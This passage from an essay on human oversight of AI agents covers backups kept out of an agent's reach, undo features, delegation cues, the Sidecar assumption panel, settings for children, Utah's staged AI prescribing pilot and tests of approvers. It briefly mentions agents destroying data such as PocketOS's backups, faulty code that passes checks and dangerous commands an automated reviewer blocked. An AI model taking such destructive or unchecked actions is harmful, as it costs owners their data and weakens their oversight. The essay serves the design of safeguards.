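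The copies also have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. William Baude's copies in Dropbox were, but PocketOS's backups were not. Extra copies take up storage and a countdown adds delay, and neither helps once a colleague has read a message.

Undo is also useless until someone notices the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily found faults that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and still felt confident in their work. An undo button is therefore more useful when the agent also runs checks that can fail visibly, such as comparing a payroll total with last month's.

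Dizon and colleagues advise designers to build previews, confirmations and undo into the steps an agent follows instead of relying on users to be careful. They haven't tested this, and their evidence about users' caution was inconclusive. But the advice holds however careful users are, because having the software keep a copy helps careless users a lot and does little harm to the rest.

### Telling people what they need to know

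Biswas and colleagues' participants carried over their impression of an agent from other tasks. Showing people how reliable an agent is at the current task might prevent this. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a cue based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Gu sorted the questions into 30 types and calculated how often each model won within each type. An agent could show its win rate for the relevant type before it starts. For types where people often called a tie, it could also ask a clarifying question or have a second model check its work.

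Gu showed that knowing the type of question helps to predict which answer people will prefer, but didn't test the cues on users. Preference also may not measure reliability well, since people often like a wrong answer that sounds right. An owner would learn more from how often the agent got similar jobs wrong. One owner's record is usually too short to show this, but a company could pool the records of many owners. The main risk is that people would overtrust the agent in a new way. Someone who reads that an agent gets 98% of travel bookings right may stop checking the complicated ones, where most of the errors could be.

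Owners also need to know what the agent has assumed on their behalf. People who rarely opened a speaker's history log are unlikely to read a full record of an agent's actions, but they might read three lines while they wait. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 daily users of agents about waits of up to several minutes. Those who watched the agent felt they were wasting time and often couldn't follow what it was doing, while those who switched to something else lost track of the task.

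The researchers then built a side panel called Sidecar and tested it with 16 people who were making short videos or web tools. While the agent worked, the panel listed decisions the agent had made without instructions, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggested other ideas to explore. The typical wait was a little over a minute.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
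| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants discovered a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. But Pu and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people caught, and everyone worked at the same large technology company. Being involved also took participants extra mental effort. Some of the panel's entries didn't help the person reading them. One designer didn't care about the choice of algorithm and would have preferred to know where the agent got its font. A summary for consumers should probably stick to assumptions the owner can judge, such as "four people, indoors, Thursday".

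Watching every move is even more tiring. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision helped, partly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions.

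### Separate settings for children

Children can approve a purchase as easily as their parents can, and a warning or a reliability figure written for adults is unlikely to help them.

An agent for families should therefore start with fixed limits for children. It could refuse to spend money, message strangers or suggest physical challenges from the web, and it could send any other important request to a parent's phone.

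The experiments with children measured whom children ask and believe, so they can't show how well such settings would work. The settings would also have drawbacks. The agent has to detect when it is talking to a child, which may mean storing a profile of the child's voice, and smart speaker owners were most bothered by recordings of children's voices. Voice recognition will also sometimes mistake an adult for a child or a child for an adult. Parents would get extra prompts, and a parent who receives 20 requests an evening may approve them as automatically as programmers do. A 15-year-old also needs different limits from a six-year-old, so someone has to update the settings as children grow.

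### Loosening control in stages

Oversight doesn't have to stay the same for the life of a system. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

| Patients | What the physician does |
| --- | --- |
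| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do at any stage. The physician supervises most closely while nobody yet knows how well the system works. The physician then steps back on a planned schedule, unlike a voice assistant owner who gradually stops reading prompts.

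If the physician finds no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could be as high as 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician notices every mistake, and they double if the physician notices only half. A physician who approves a long run of good prescriptions may also become less attentive, as Anthropic's testers seemed to.

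A weekly sample is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose the physician checks five prescriptions a week. If a change in the software makes 10% of prescriptions wrong, the physician has an 88% chance of checking at least one wrong prescription within four weeks. If it makes 0.1% wrong, the chance is 2%. Rare but serious errors therefore need other safeguards, such as the restricted list of treatments.

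Consumers' agents could follow a similar path, at first only preparing drafts, then taking actions the customer can undo, and finally acting with occasional checks. Each kind of task would need its own count of successes, and the count should start again when the company replaces the model. This would be so slow that someone who books two flights a year would never reach the second stage, and the company would have to rely on other customers' results.

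### Why keep human approval at all?

When the stakes are high enough, human review is worth having even if reviewers pay poor attention. If a mistake would cost $1 million instead of $1,000, a prompt that catches only 5% of bad actions saves $100 on average and takes 10 cents' worth of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did.

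People also know things that an automated reviewer doesn't. Software can recognize a command that would erase a database, but only the owner knows which of two Johns should get the birth announcement. Anthropic's experiment provides little support for this argument, since its testers caught just six commands that the reviewer had allowed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But those commands were dangerous whoever had asked for them, so the testers couldn't use knowledge that only they had.

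The other main reason is accountability. If an agent signs a lease or files a tax return, somebody has to answer for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems from OpenAI and Amazon that pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Such a record shows who approved what and what they could see at the time, and it also gives that person the standing to refuse.

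A recorded click is poor evidence that anyone made a decision, which weakens the argument that approval supports accountability. If a company shows its users hundreds of approval prompts a day and they catch 5% of dangerous actions, holding them responsible for the other 95% mostly protects the company. Approval supports accountability only when the person has few enough decisions to consider each one, enough information to judge it, and the power to stop the action.

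An organization can test whether its approvers meet that standard by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that wouldn't really run, as Anthropic did. Twenty tests would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 5% from 50%. The tests would add a few prompts to everyone's day, but people who know that some prompts are tests have a reason to read them.
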